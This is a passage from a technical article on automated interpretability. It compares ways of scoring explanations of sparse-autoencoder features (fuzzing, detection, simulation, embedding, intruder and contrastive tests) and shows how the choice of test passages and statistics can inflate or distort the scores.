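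Chen describes a simpler method in the current version of delphi, which puts the wrong marks on passages where the feature is never active. The scorer can now reject a wrong example either because the marked tokens don't fit the explanation or because the whole passage is about something else. This makes the scorer's task easier, but it partly defeats the purpose of fuzzing, which was to make the subject of the passage useless as a clue.

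The scores in the 2025 paper are too high for a scorer that accepts nearly every example. Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of 0.76, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. To reach 0.76, a scorer that is right on every activating example must also reject 52% of the non-activating ones.

The newer design also has a flaw. By default, delphi's test passages are 32 tokens long, and the code always marks the 25th token and a few others in non-activating passages, but only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark on the 25th token. Chen found that answering yes whenever that token is unmarked, without using the explanation or the text, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

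Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results, which came from a fork of delphi's predecessor, have a similar flaw. Most of the passages are 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of the activating ones have their strongest activation on the middle token. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, answering yes whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the explanations. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. The non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones 1.9, and a second rule that used only the number of marks, not their reconstructed positions, scored 0.969.

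These rules show that a scorer could get the right answers from the marks alone, but not that language models do so. The middle-token rule gives the wrong answer on only 16 of the passages shown to each scorer Chen checked, and the scorers mostly got those right. It is less clear whether they use the number of marks, because they tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was more accurate. A scorer that relied on the marks would have scored well above 0.5 with any explanation, but the median score with the random explanations in Paulo and colleagues' paper was 0.51. That control covers only their setup, so anyone running a later version of the code needs to repeat it.

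Chen also proves a limit on what such rules can achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the marks on activating and non-activating passages. It is the largest difference between the two groups in how often the answer is yes, across all possible yes-or-no questions about the marks. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, TV is zero and no rule that uses only the marks can beat 0.5 on average. Chen therefore proposes copying the mark positions for each non-activating passage from a randomly chosen activating one, but has not built or tested a set made this way.

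### When the two scores differ

A high fuzzing score with a low detection score means the explanation identifies the right tokens but gives the wrong context or describes it too vaguely. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When "is" is marked, the scorer only needs to recognize that it is a linking verb. Without the marks, the scorer has to decide which passages activate the feature, and the explanation doesn't help much because linking verbs are so common.

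A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the explanation identifies the right context but not the right tokens. Suppose a feature is active only on the words "tight end", and its explanation is "text about American football". The scorer can pick out the football passages, so detection is high. In the original fuzzing test, it would also accept wrong marks on "coach" or "quarterback", so fuzzing would be low. When the wrong marks are in passages about other subjects, as in the newer design, the scorer can reject them all, and the explanation scores high on both tests despite this error.

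### Surprisal and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues also introduced surprisal scoring and embedding scoring, which test whether an explanation separates activating from non-activating text. Both methods give each passage a number instead of a yes or no. Paulo and colleagues summarize these numbers with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. They also introduced intervention scoring, which tests what a feature does to the model's output.

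This curve plots the share of activating passages whose number is above a cut-off against the share of non-activating passages above it, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting as half. The area is 1 if every activating passage ranks above every non-activating one, and 0.5 if the numbers are unrelated to the feature.

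*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a later study of scoring reliability, reports detection and fuzzing scores as AUROCs. With yes-or-no answers, the AUROC equals balanced accuracy. Detection can also produce graded numbers if the researcher records the probability that the scorer assigns to "1" rather than the digit it writes. A mistake made with low confidence then lowers the score less than one made with high confidence.

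Surprisal scoring uses a language model's own predictions of the text. If an explanation is right, it should make activating passages easier to predict. For a passage x and an explanation z, the gain is

G(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where p(x | z) is the probability the scorer gives to the passage after reading the explanation, and z₀ is the fixed default description "Various unrelated sentences". Subtracting the second term matters because some passages are easy to predict whatever comes before them.

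Suppose an activating passage about a tight end has a log-probability of −60 after the default description and −52 after the explanation, a gain of 8. Two other activating passages have gains of 5 and 1, and two non-activating passages have gains of 2 and −1. These passages form six pairs of one activating and one non-activating passage. The activating passage has the higher gain in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding the same amount to every gain would not change the AUROC, so an explanation does not score higher by making all text equally easier to predict.

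The scorer was the base version of Llama 3.1 70b, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Its prompt contained several descriptions, each followed by matching sentences, so that the model would use a description to predict what comes next. The gain in prediction is measured over every token in the passage. If a feature responds to one common word, its explanation may improve the prediction of only one token, and chance differences on the other tokens could easily hide that improvement.

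Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Paulo and colleagues embed the explanation, with an instruction to retrieve related sentences, and embed each test passage separately. They then compute the cosine similarity between the query q and each passage d:

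cos(q, d) = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The cosine similarity between the explanation's embedding, used as the query, and a passage's embedding is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is the AUROC of these similarities. The embedding model had only 400 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar scores. The method suits explanations that name a subject, because the embeddings of passages on that subject should be close to the query. It works less well for grammatical patterns, since a sentence containing a conjunction is not usually about conjunctions.

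### Generation scoring

In generation scoring, a language model instead uses the explanation to write ten passages that should activate the feature. The researchers then run the subject model and its SAE on these passages, and the score is the number that activate the feature.

This penalizes explanations that are too broad. Given "the word stop", the model may well write about bus stops, which leave the "don't stop" feature inactive. An explanation that is too narrow can still get a perfect score, because every sentence containing "don't stop" activates the feature and the model doesn't have to write "won't stop". A broad explanation can also pass if the model happens to choose sentences with "don't".

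EleutherAI tried generation scoring on 300 explanations of GPT-2 features and found that a significant fraction failed to produce sentences that activated the feature. The explanations may have left out essential context, or the model may have written poor examples. Generation scoring is a useful complement to detection and fuzzing because it doesn't need well-chosen counterexamples. When an explanation is too broad, the model writes text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature.

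### Which examples the explainer reads

The explainer's examples can come from the strongest activations only, as in OpenAI's method, or from the whole range. EleutherAI compared these choices in 2024 and found that the top examples led to narrow explanations that failed on weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9b, with test passages from all ten deciles. These are the median scores:

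| Source of the explainer's examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The differences are small, and embedding scoring reverses the ranking. Explanations generated from the strongest activations were better at rejecting non-activating passages, but they missed more of the activating ones, especially in the lowest deciles. EleutherAI points out that an explainer should do better when its examples resemble those in the test, so part of the advantage of sampling from the whole range comes from testing on the whole range. A test restricted to the strongest activations would not have shown that explanations generated from them miss weaker ones.

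Scores for individual features can differ far more than the medians. One feature is active on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". Given the top examples, the explainer described only the concept of a buffer, and the explanation scored 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it included the other words, and the explanation scored 0.93. For a second feature, the top examples led to the better explanation, which was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89. The wider sample led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Weak activations can reveal a missing part of the pattern or obscure it with noise, and the explainer cannot predict which will happen.

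Delphi now offers a third option, a contrastive explainer that receives both activating passages and non-activating passages with similar meanings. A word or subject common to both groups is not enough to activate the feature, and this evidence may help the explainer correct a broad explanation before any scorer tests it.

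## How do Anthropic's contrastive tests work, and do they score explanations?

Anthropic began scoring SAE features by simulation in 2023 and introduced two contrastive tests in August 2024. In these tests, a Claude model reads examples of text that activates a feature and then makes a choice about new text. The tests use no written explanation, so they measure how predictable the feature is, whereas simulation and detection measure how well one written explanation predicts it.

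### Simulation on sparse features

Bricken and colleagues applied OpenAI's simulation method to the features of a one-layer model, with Claude 2 as both explainer and simulator, but they changed the test passages and the correlation. For a sparse feature, top-and-random sampling mainly tests whether the simulator can tell the largest activations from zero. To include the weaker activations, they divided each feature's range into intervals and scored it on 60 snippets of nine tokens:

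| Source of the snippets | Number |
|---|---|
| Strongest interval of activations | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two from each | 24 |
| Random text | 10 |
| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 20 |

The snippets in the last group contain the right word in the wrong setting. For a feature active on "the" in text about machine learning, these would be snippets with "the" in text about other subjects. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would score lower on this test because the simulator would wrongly predict activity on a third of the snippets.

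The score was the Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank before computing the usual correlation. In the earlier "next Friday" example, the true activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2 become the ranks 2, 2, 5, 2 and 4, because the three zeros share the average of ranks 1, 2 and 3. The score of "days of the week" falls from 0.97 to 0.79, and that of "times of day", which predicts only the weaker activation, rises from 0.00 to 0.40. Ranking gives more credit for predicting weak activations, which suits a test that deliberately includes them. Bricken and colleagues also computed Pearson correlations and reached almost identical conclusions. Features scored significantly better than neurons on both measures.

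Features are active far more often in the 60 snippets than in ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each token according to how common its kind of snippet is in ordinary text. Nearly all the weight then fell on the random snippets, and many features' scores dropped close to zero. With this weighting, a few false positives ruin a good explanation's score, while an overly narrow explanation can score well because the simulator predicts zero almost everywhere.

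A high score shows that a feature follows a describable pattern in text, but such a pattern can also appear in a network that has learned nothing. In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the language model, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The SAE's features had a higher median simulation score than those from the original model. Many of them were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them easy to describe and predict. Among the features not tied to a single token, those from the original model scored higher. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on randomly initialized models can get scores surprisingly similar to those from fully trained ones.

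### A rubric for specificity

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulation pipeline on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Claude 3 Opus wrote the explanations and predicted the activations. Explanations of 100 random features from an SAE with about a million features scored significantly higher on average than explanations of 100 random neurons.

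They also introduced a simpler measure, in which Claude 3 Opus rates how well a proposed interpretation fits a piece of activating text:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text around it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

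Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked features. One of the features was for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

The rubric covers only text on which the feature is active, so it measures recall and cannot show that an explanation is too broad. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found it harder to measure whether a feature is active whenever its description fits, partly because unbiased text about a concept is hard to generate. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Those sentences refer to the bridge very directly, so the check reveals little about less direct references.

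*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the feature's name. Its author estimates by eye, from the published graph, that fewer than 10% of the activations are strong enough for "Golden Gate Bridge" to be a good description. Templeton and colleagues defend their focus on strong activations by arguing that these affect the model's behavior most. Both positions can be right, because the name can describe the feature well when the feature most affects the model's behavior and still be wrong most of the time the feature is active. The first of the August 2024 tests also involves a choice between counting activations equally and weighting them by strength.

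### The contrastive eval

Researchers often look for a feature that represents a concept by comparing two texts, one with the concept and one without it. A feature active on only one of them should relate to the difference. Anthropic found that this method often fails, as with its "flower" feature, which doesn't activate on some flowers. The contrastive eval measures how often the method fails.

1. Take a concept from a list of about 100, which ranges from photosynthesis and sarcasm to imbalanced parentheses in code and sham elections in a dictatorship.
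2. Have a language model write one sentence that involves the concept and a second that does not, but is otherwise as similar as possible.
3. Find a feature that is active on exactly one of the two sentences.
4. Give Claude a set of passages that activate the feature, with the most active tokens and their activations, followed by the two sentences. Claude reasons step by step and names the sentence that it expects to activate the feature.

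For the concept "apples", the pair might be "She left the apples on the table" and "She left the keys on the table". Claude should choose the first sentence if the passages are all about fruit, but if they are about tables, it can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right.

Anthropic averages the results in two ways. The plain average is the share of correct answers. The weighted average counts each answer in proportion to how strongly the sentence activated the feature:

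weighted accuracy = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and wᵢ is the feature's activation on the sentence divided by its maximum over the SAE's training data. Suppose there are four trials with weights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and Claude is right only on the first two. The plain average is 0.50, no better than guessing, but the weighted average is 1.4/1.6, or 0.88. The two figures together show that the feature is predictable when it is strongly active and unpredictable when it is weakly active. The weighted figure is also noisier, because a few trials dominate it. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², these four trials carry only as much information as 2.4 equally weighted ones.

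The test is good at exposing features with unexplained gaps in their activation. If both sentences describe flowers but only one activates the "flower" feature, the example passages don't help identify which one. The test is less useful for features unrelated to the list of concepts, because it excludes any feature that is active on both sentences or neither.

A scorer might also beat 50% without understanding the feature, by choosing the more distinctive sentence. This would work fairly well if most features in the test are active on the sentence with the unusual concept. The scorer's accuracy when given passages from an unrelated feature would show how well this strategy works, and would then be the right baseline instead of 50%. Anthropic reports that both of its tests passed sanity checks after it revised the prompts.

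### The sort eval

The sort eval addresses two other worries. First, a feature's strongest activations may look consistent while its weaker ones are about something else. Second, SAEs contain clusters of closely related features that seem to represent similar concepts but activate in different contexts. Separate interpretations are of little use if nobody can tell the features in a cluster apart.

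In this test, Claude receives the passages that most strongly activate each of two features. It then receives a new passage and has to decide which of the two features the passage activates. Random guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

In a simple model, the scorer is always right on the share s of a feature's activations that follow the pattern in its top passages, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/2, so a score of 0.80 would mean that only 60% of the activations follow the pattern. A polysemantic feature would lose points this way if its top passages were all academic citations but it was also active on Korean text.

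The choice of the second feature determines how hard the test is. If a "don't stop" feature is paired with one for Python code, the scorer can sort every passage correctly using only the fact that the first feature involves ordinary English. If it is paired with a feature that is active on "stop" in "bus stop" and "stop sign", the scorer has to use the words before "stop". Anthropic later compared SAEs using randomly selected pairs. Two features drawn at random from hundreds of thousands are rarely related, so that version tests whether each feature is consistent but does little to test whether neighboring features are distinguishable.

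### From scoring features to scoring explanations

Neither of Anthropic's tests scores explanations. The prompt gives Claude examples rather than an explanation, and Claude works out the pattern and applies it in one step. If one explainer described the feature as "the word 'stop'" and another as "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", the tests couldn't rank the two explanations. The explainer therefore can't cause a low score, but the result still depends on the scorer as well as the feature.

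Using the tests to score explanations would require replacing the example passages with explanations. The contrastive eval would then present one explanation and two sentences, and the sort eval would present two explanations and one passage. In the sort eval, a poor explanation of one feature could distort the other explanation's score, so each explanation would need to be paired with many others.

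The second change is to the test text. The list of concepts was not written for any particular feature, and most of its sentence pairs would not separate a good explanation of the "stop" feature from a bad one. Separating them requires pairs on which the explanations disagree, such as "Please don't stop here" and "The bus stop is here". The sort eval needs neighboring features for the same purpose.

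Both versions are worth running on the same trials. If the scorer gets 85% right from the example passages and 70% right from the explanation, the 15-point gap measures what the explanation leaves out, because the feature, the scorer and the test text are the same. If the scorer gets 70% either way, the explanation conveys about as much as the examples do, and the 30-point shortfall comes from the feature or the scorer.

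### Comparing autoencoders

Anthropic developed its tests to compare SAEs, and a score that needs no explanations suits that purpose. By mid-2024, outside researchers had proposed several changes to the standard SAE. A replication in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, confirmed that two of them, Gated and TopK SAEs, gave a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features. That did not show that the features were easier to interpret, because the new designs might do well on the number of active features merely by optimizing it more directly.

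In August 2024, Anthropic tested six SAE variants on a medium-sized model. The standard SAE had about 260,000 features, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, did all the scoring. To choose among many candidate metrics, the researchers first trained standard SAEs with different numbers of features and amounts of data, and checked which metrics improved reliably as the training loss fell. They kept three: the sort eval on random pairs, and the plain and weighted versions of the contrastive eval.

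Anthropic then compared the designs at equal reconstruction error, with the same number of features and amount of training data. The new designs all beat the standard SAE, but their scores were too close to rank them. Anthropic concluded that its tests were probably not sensitive enough to distinguish them, and suggested choosing on other grounds, such as ease of use.

### Is the choice of metrics circular?

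The researchers chose their metrics on the assumption that a lower training loss means better features. Templeton and colleagues had found some evidence for this, as SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they called the loss an imperfect measure and had little confidence that it was the best one.

The comparison of designs is not strictly circular. The metrics had to track the loss among standard SAEs of different sizes, but Gated and TopK SAEs could still have scored lower than standard SAEs at the same reconstruction error.

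A more serious weakness of the selection step is that it could not have shown the assumption to be false. If larger SAEs have less interpretable features in some respect, an accurate measure of that respect would get worse as the loss fell, and the researchers would have discarded it as unreliable. This is a realistic possibility, because *SAEBench*, a public benchmark for SAEs, found that two of its metrics got worse with scale for every design it had tested before Matryoshka SAEs, a later type. One of these metrics measures feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, leaving gaps in the general feature. Anthropic's procedure would probably have rejected both metrics.

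The procedure could also keep a metric that measures something other than interpretability, as long as the metric improves when the loss falls. Anthropic says the new designs' better scores validate its method of analysis, but that result was expected, and a metric that simply gave sparser features higher scores might have produced it too.

A stronger validation needs a standard that doesn't depend on the loss, such as artificial data whose true features are known in advance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in such data. SAE training minimizes the loss, so this result undermines the assumption that the loss is a good guide to feature quality. It doesn't show that Anthropic's metrics are wrong, since a feature can be easy to predict without matching any of the true ones.

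Anthropic continued to use both tests in 2025, on cross-layer transcoders. These are related to SAEs, but they read a model's activations at one layer and reconstruct the outputs of the feed-forward parts of that layer and later ones. Both scores rose as the transcoders grew. Cross-layer transcoders scored higher than transcoders trained separately for each layer, and both kinds scored much higher than neurons. To test neurons, the researchers had to set activations below a threshold to zero, because a test of which text activates a neuron needs text on which the neuron is inactive. They still relied heavily on their own reading of the features, and regarded interpretability as ultimately a qualitative property.

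### Finding the intruder

Human judgment is another standard that does not depend on the loss. Paulo and Belrose used it to check intruder detection, their test that uses no explanations. They question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits in a sentence. In their view, a feature is interpretable if a person can grasp its pattern intuitively and use it to tell activating text from other text.

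Each trial has five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature and come from the same decile of activation strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The activating tokens are marked, and the intruder has a similar number of marks on randomly chosen tokens. The scorer has to identify the intruder, so chance accuracy is 20%. A feature's score is the scorer's accuracy averaged over the ten deciles.

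The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. These figures are not directly comparable with accuracies on Anthropic's tests, because the number of options affects how often a guess is right. A scorer that guesses whenever it doesn't recognize the answer would reach 65% accuracy by recognizing 56% of answers with five options, but only 30% with two.

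Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ones, though the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.90. People mostly found the features easier than Claude did, which suggests that Claude was not relying on obscure patterns that people miss. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8b, was right only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ones. The test therefore still needs a capable scorer, even though it skips the explanation.

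The human scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing F1 and 0.50 with detection F1. The correlation with fuzzing may be higher because fuzzing and intruder detection both mark the tokens, while detection does not. The marks may also make the intruder easier to spot. Many features are active on several adjacent tokens, so an intruder with scattered marks could stand out even to someone who hasn't worked out what the feature represents. Every intruder activates some other feature, so the researchers could have made the marks look more natural by marking the tokens on which that feature is active.

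In a second version of the test, all five passages activate the same feature, but the intruder comes from a different decile. If the feature only registered whether one concept was present, its strong and weak activations would look alike, and accuracy would stay near the 20% expected by chance. Llama 3.1 70b was right 51% of the time when four passages came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one. With the deciles reversed, its accuracy fell to about 13%. The difference seems to arise because only the strong activations establish a clear pattern for the intruder to break. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features are not both binary and limited to a single meaning. This is evidence against treating all activations as equivalent, as detection and fuzzing do.

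They also tried replacing the large language model with an embedding model of only 22 million parameters. This method, called example embedding scoring, checks whether an activating passage is closer, on average, to other activating passages than to non-activating ones, and the reverse for a non-activating passage. It is very fast, but its scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human intruder scores. The embedding model represents the passage as a whole and probably can't interpret the marks, so it does badly on features that depend on a particular word.

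## How does the choice of test text change a score?

Simulation, detection and Anthropic's tests differ in both the task they give the scorer and the passages they use. Some of the differences in scores that people attribute to the tasks come from the passages. Keeping the task fixed and changing only the text shows how much.

### One explanation, three test sets

Suppose five of every 1,000 passages contain "stop", and one of those five activates the "don't stop" feature. Given the explanation "the word 'stop'", a scorer that makes no mistakes says yes to all five. Recall is 1/1 and precision is 1/5, or 0.2. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the Pearson correlation between the answers and the truth is 0.45. For any explanation with perfect recall, this yes-or-no correlation simplifies to

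r = √(precision × (1 − f))

where f is the false-positive rate, meaning the share of non-activating passages that the scorer accepts. Here f is 4/999, or 0.4%, so r = √(0.2 × 0.996) = 0.45.

If the same explanation is tested on 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones, the scorer still accepts 0.4% of the non-activating passages, or 0.4 of a passage on average. Its accuracy is therefore about 99.8%, and r is 0.996. Precision rises from 0.2 to 0.996 only because half the test passages activate the feature, compared with one in 1,000 in ordinary text. The broad explanation gets a perfect score on about two-thirds of such test sets, because they contain no misleading "stop".

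If all 100 non-activating passages contain "stop", the scorer labels all 200 passages as activating. Accuracy is then 50%, and the correlation is undefined because the labels never vary.

The table adds the narrow explanation "'stop' after 'don't'", with a recall of 0.6 as before.

| Test passages | "stop": accuracy | "stop": r | "stop" after "don't": accuracy | "stop" after "don't": r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
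| Ordinary text | 99.6% | 0.45 | 99.96% | 0.77 |
| 100 activating, 100 random | 99.8% | 1.00 | 80% | 0.65 |
| 100 activating, 100 others with "stop" | 50% | undefined | 80% | 0.65 |

In ordinary text, the narrow explanation has the higher correlation. On the balanced set, the broad explanation scores much higher than the narrow one when the negatives are random, but lower when every negative contains "stop". Accuracy is almost useless in ordinary text because a scorer that labels every passage negative would be right 99.9% of the time.

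### Is simulation biased toward recall?

EleutherAI argues that a simulator with a broad explanation could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. In the table, however, the broad explanation gets a near-perfect correlation only when activating passages are greatly overrepresented, and it scores much lower on ordinary text.

The same is true when the simulator predicts every token. Suppose a test uses 200 passages of 32 tokens, 100 of which contain one active "stop" each, and codes activations as yes or no. With random negatives, the broad explanation scores 0.998. With a misleading "stop" in each of the 100 negatives, it scores 0.70, while the correct explanation would score 1. So simulation detects the error if the passages include cases that expose it. Anthropic's 2023 simulation test deliberately included such cases.

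EleutherAI's criticism therefore holds for simulation as people usually run it, with top-and-random sampling, but not for correlation in general. The criticism applies equally to detection with random negatives, as EleutherAI acknowledges.

Simulation scoring usually mixes the most strongly activating passages with random ones. OpenAI's random passages don't have to activate the neuron, and Transluce added five random passages to its 20 top ones. Paulo and colleagues call this mix standard in one place, but elsewhere they incorrectly write that simulation is traditionally done only on activating examples and ignores how an explanation handles the rest. Their own simulation scores used 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. Even in a strongly activating passage, most tokens are inactive, and false predictions on those tokens lower the score.

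The second description is correct that random passages add little. If 0.5% of passages contain "stop", the chance that at least one of five random passages contains it is about 2.5%. Paulo and colleagues explain that researchers accept the bias because a sample rich in activations gives a less noisy score for the same number of passages, and simulating hundreds of passages per feature takes a lot of compute.

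### Statistics that miss a broad explanation

Two sanity tests by Oikarinen and colleagues measure how well different statistics detect explanations that are too narrow or too broad. Both use a neuron whose correct description is known and a list of labels recording which inputs contain the concept. The Missing Labels Test imitates an explanation that is too narrow by erasing half of the positive labels at random. The Extra Labels Test imitates one that is too broad by adding as many false labels, at random, as there are true ones. For an ideal neuron, active on exactly the inputs originally labeled positive, the Missing Labels Test halves recall and the Extra Labels Test halves precision.

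A sound statistic should drop after either change. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each statistic to run from 0 to 1 and passed it only if it dropped by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases. They tested the statistics on real neurons and probes from image and language models, and on simulated ideal neurons with different activation frequencies.

Five statistics, including Pearson correlation and F1, passed both the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test. Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC and top-and-random correlation failed the Extra Labels Test, so they favor broad explanations. Precision failed the Missing Labels Test. Plain accuracy and Spearman correlation failed both.

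For ideal neurons, rarity made the difference. These are the shares of trials in which the score dropped noticeably after the number of positive labels doubled:

| Inputs that contain the concept | Correlation, all inputs | Correlation, top-and-random | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 22.6% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% | 0% |

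The balanced accuracy column follows from a short calculation. If a share γ of inputs contains the concept, the false labels also cover a share γ of all inputs, so the false-positive rate is γ/(1 − γ). Balanced accuracy falls by half of that. With γ = 1% the drop is 0.005, and with γ = 0.1% it is 0.0005, which is below the threshold. Even if the threshold is arbitrary and balanced accuracy still ranks the correct explanation first, a difference of 0.0005 is too small to rely on in practice. On a test with 100 passages of each kind, a single answer changes the score by 0.005, ten times that difference.

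F1 behaves differently because it depends on precision. After the doubling, it falls from 1 to 0.67, however rare the concept is. Correlation falls to about 0.71 for any rare concept.

The top-and-random column has an even simpler explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. The score can hardly change unless at least one random input has a false label. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 92.8%, with γ = 10%, 22.2% with γ = 1%, and 2.5% with γ = 0.1%. These are close to the measured figures, so the failure depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes a counterexample.

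Adding false labels at random only roughly approximates an overly broad explanation, whose errors fall on related inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real superclasses (such as "animal" for "dog") and got essentially identical results.

Spearman correlation failed where Pearson correlation passed, probably because of how tied values were ranked. The simulated neurons were yes-or-no, and for two yes-or-no lists the two correlations are equal as long as tied values share their average rank. The failure may therefore not apply to Anthropic's first feature scores, which used Spearman correlation, if they average the ranks of ties.

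In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions, mostly in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron represents one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect statistic would get 1 and random guessing about 0.

| Statistic | Result |
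|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, all inputs | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.84 |
| F1 or intersection over union | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 |

The first and last rows use the same formula on different inputs. Some of the gap between their scores may be noise, because the top-and-random version used only 50 inputs. A correlation on 50 uniformly drawn inputs would have shown how much of the gap was noise. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that final-layer neurons may differ from hidden-layer neurons.

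Even a statistic that passes can give a misleading score if the test set lacks counterexamples. F1 for the explanation "the word 'stop'" is 0.33 in ordinary text but 0.998 on a set of 100 activating and 100 random passages. The passing grades apply to statistics computed over all inputs, or a fair sample of them, so they don't apply to an F1 score from a balanced detection test.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that some of OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations had fairly low F1 scores. Top-and-random sampling may explain the difference, as Oikarinen and colleagues argue.

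### Fourteen sequences per feature

The automated interpretability test in *SAEBench* uses another mix. GPT-4o mini writes an explanation of each feature, then reads 14 shuffled sequences and predicts which ones activate it:

- ten random sequences
- two with the strongest activations
- two drawn with probability proportional to their activation

The score is plain accuracy, averaged over 1,000 features. If none of the random sequences activates the feature, a scorer that always says no gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%. In EleutherAI's balanced tests, the same scorer would get 50%. A score of 0.75 is therefore respectable for detection, but here it is only about four points better than always saying no.

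The broad "stop" explanation would average about 99.7%, because a set of ten random sequences contains a misleading "stop" only about 4% of the time. An explanation that fits only the two strongest of the four activating sequences would still get 12/14, or 86%. Neither kind of error lowers the score much, since random sequences rarely contain a counterexample to an overly broad explanation, and an overly narrow one can get at most four sequences wrong.

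Sequence length also affects the score. SAEBench uses sequences of 128 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues use 32. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000, independently of the other tokens, is active somewhere in 12% of 128-token sequences but only 3% of 32-token ones. Short sequences also cut off context, so Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that track something over more than 32 tokens.

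### Finding harder negatives

A hard negative is a passage that resembles activating passages but doesn't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues point out that random text can't replace hard negatives, because most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data and random passages rarely contain the relevant token.

Hard negatives can come from neighboring features. An SAE with room for more features often splits a general one into several specific ones, which tend to have similar learned directions. In its 2024 work, EleutherAI measured the cosine similarity between decoder directions (the dᵢ in the SAE's reconstruction formula) and used similar features to find counterexamples. For the "don't stop" feature, a neighbor might respond to "stop" in "bus stop", and the passages that activate it would be good negatives.

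The two features can also be active on the same passage. If the test counts that passage as a negative, a scorer that correctly accepts it loses a point. EleutherAI said its approach did not thoroughly account for this, and put the results in an appendix. The fix is to run the subject model and SAE on every candidate negative and discard those that activate the target feature.

Another approach is to use an embedding model to find the non-activating passages closest in meaning to the activating ones. Delphi's contrastive explainer uses such passages. Searching by meaning works best for features that respond to a topic. For a feature that responds to the word "stop", the nearest passages may be about giving up or quitting without containing the word, whereas a keyword search would find bus stops and stop signs.

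The third approach is to write the negatives, as Anthropic does with its pairs of nearly identical sentences. Text written for the test can isolate a difference that is rare in a corpus. EleutherAI considered asking a model for counterexamples but expected this to be hard, because models are not good at consistently writing text that almost contains a concept. Here too, the only way to confirm that the feature is inactive is to run the subject model on the text.

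Paulo and colleagues cite two works from 2024, by Juang and colleagues and by Macgrath, as showing that a significant fraction of explanations cannot distinguish highly similar features. They give no percentage, which would depend on how similar the paired features were. The claim is consistent with EleutherAI's generation test, in which text generated from many explanations did not activate the feature.

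### When hard negatives are too hard

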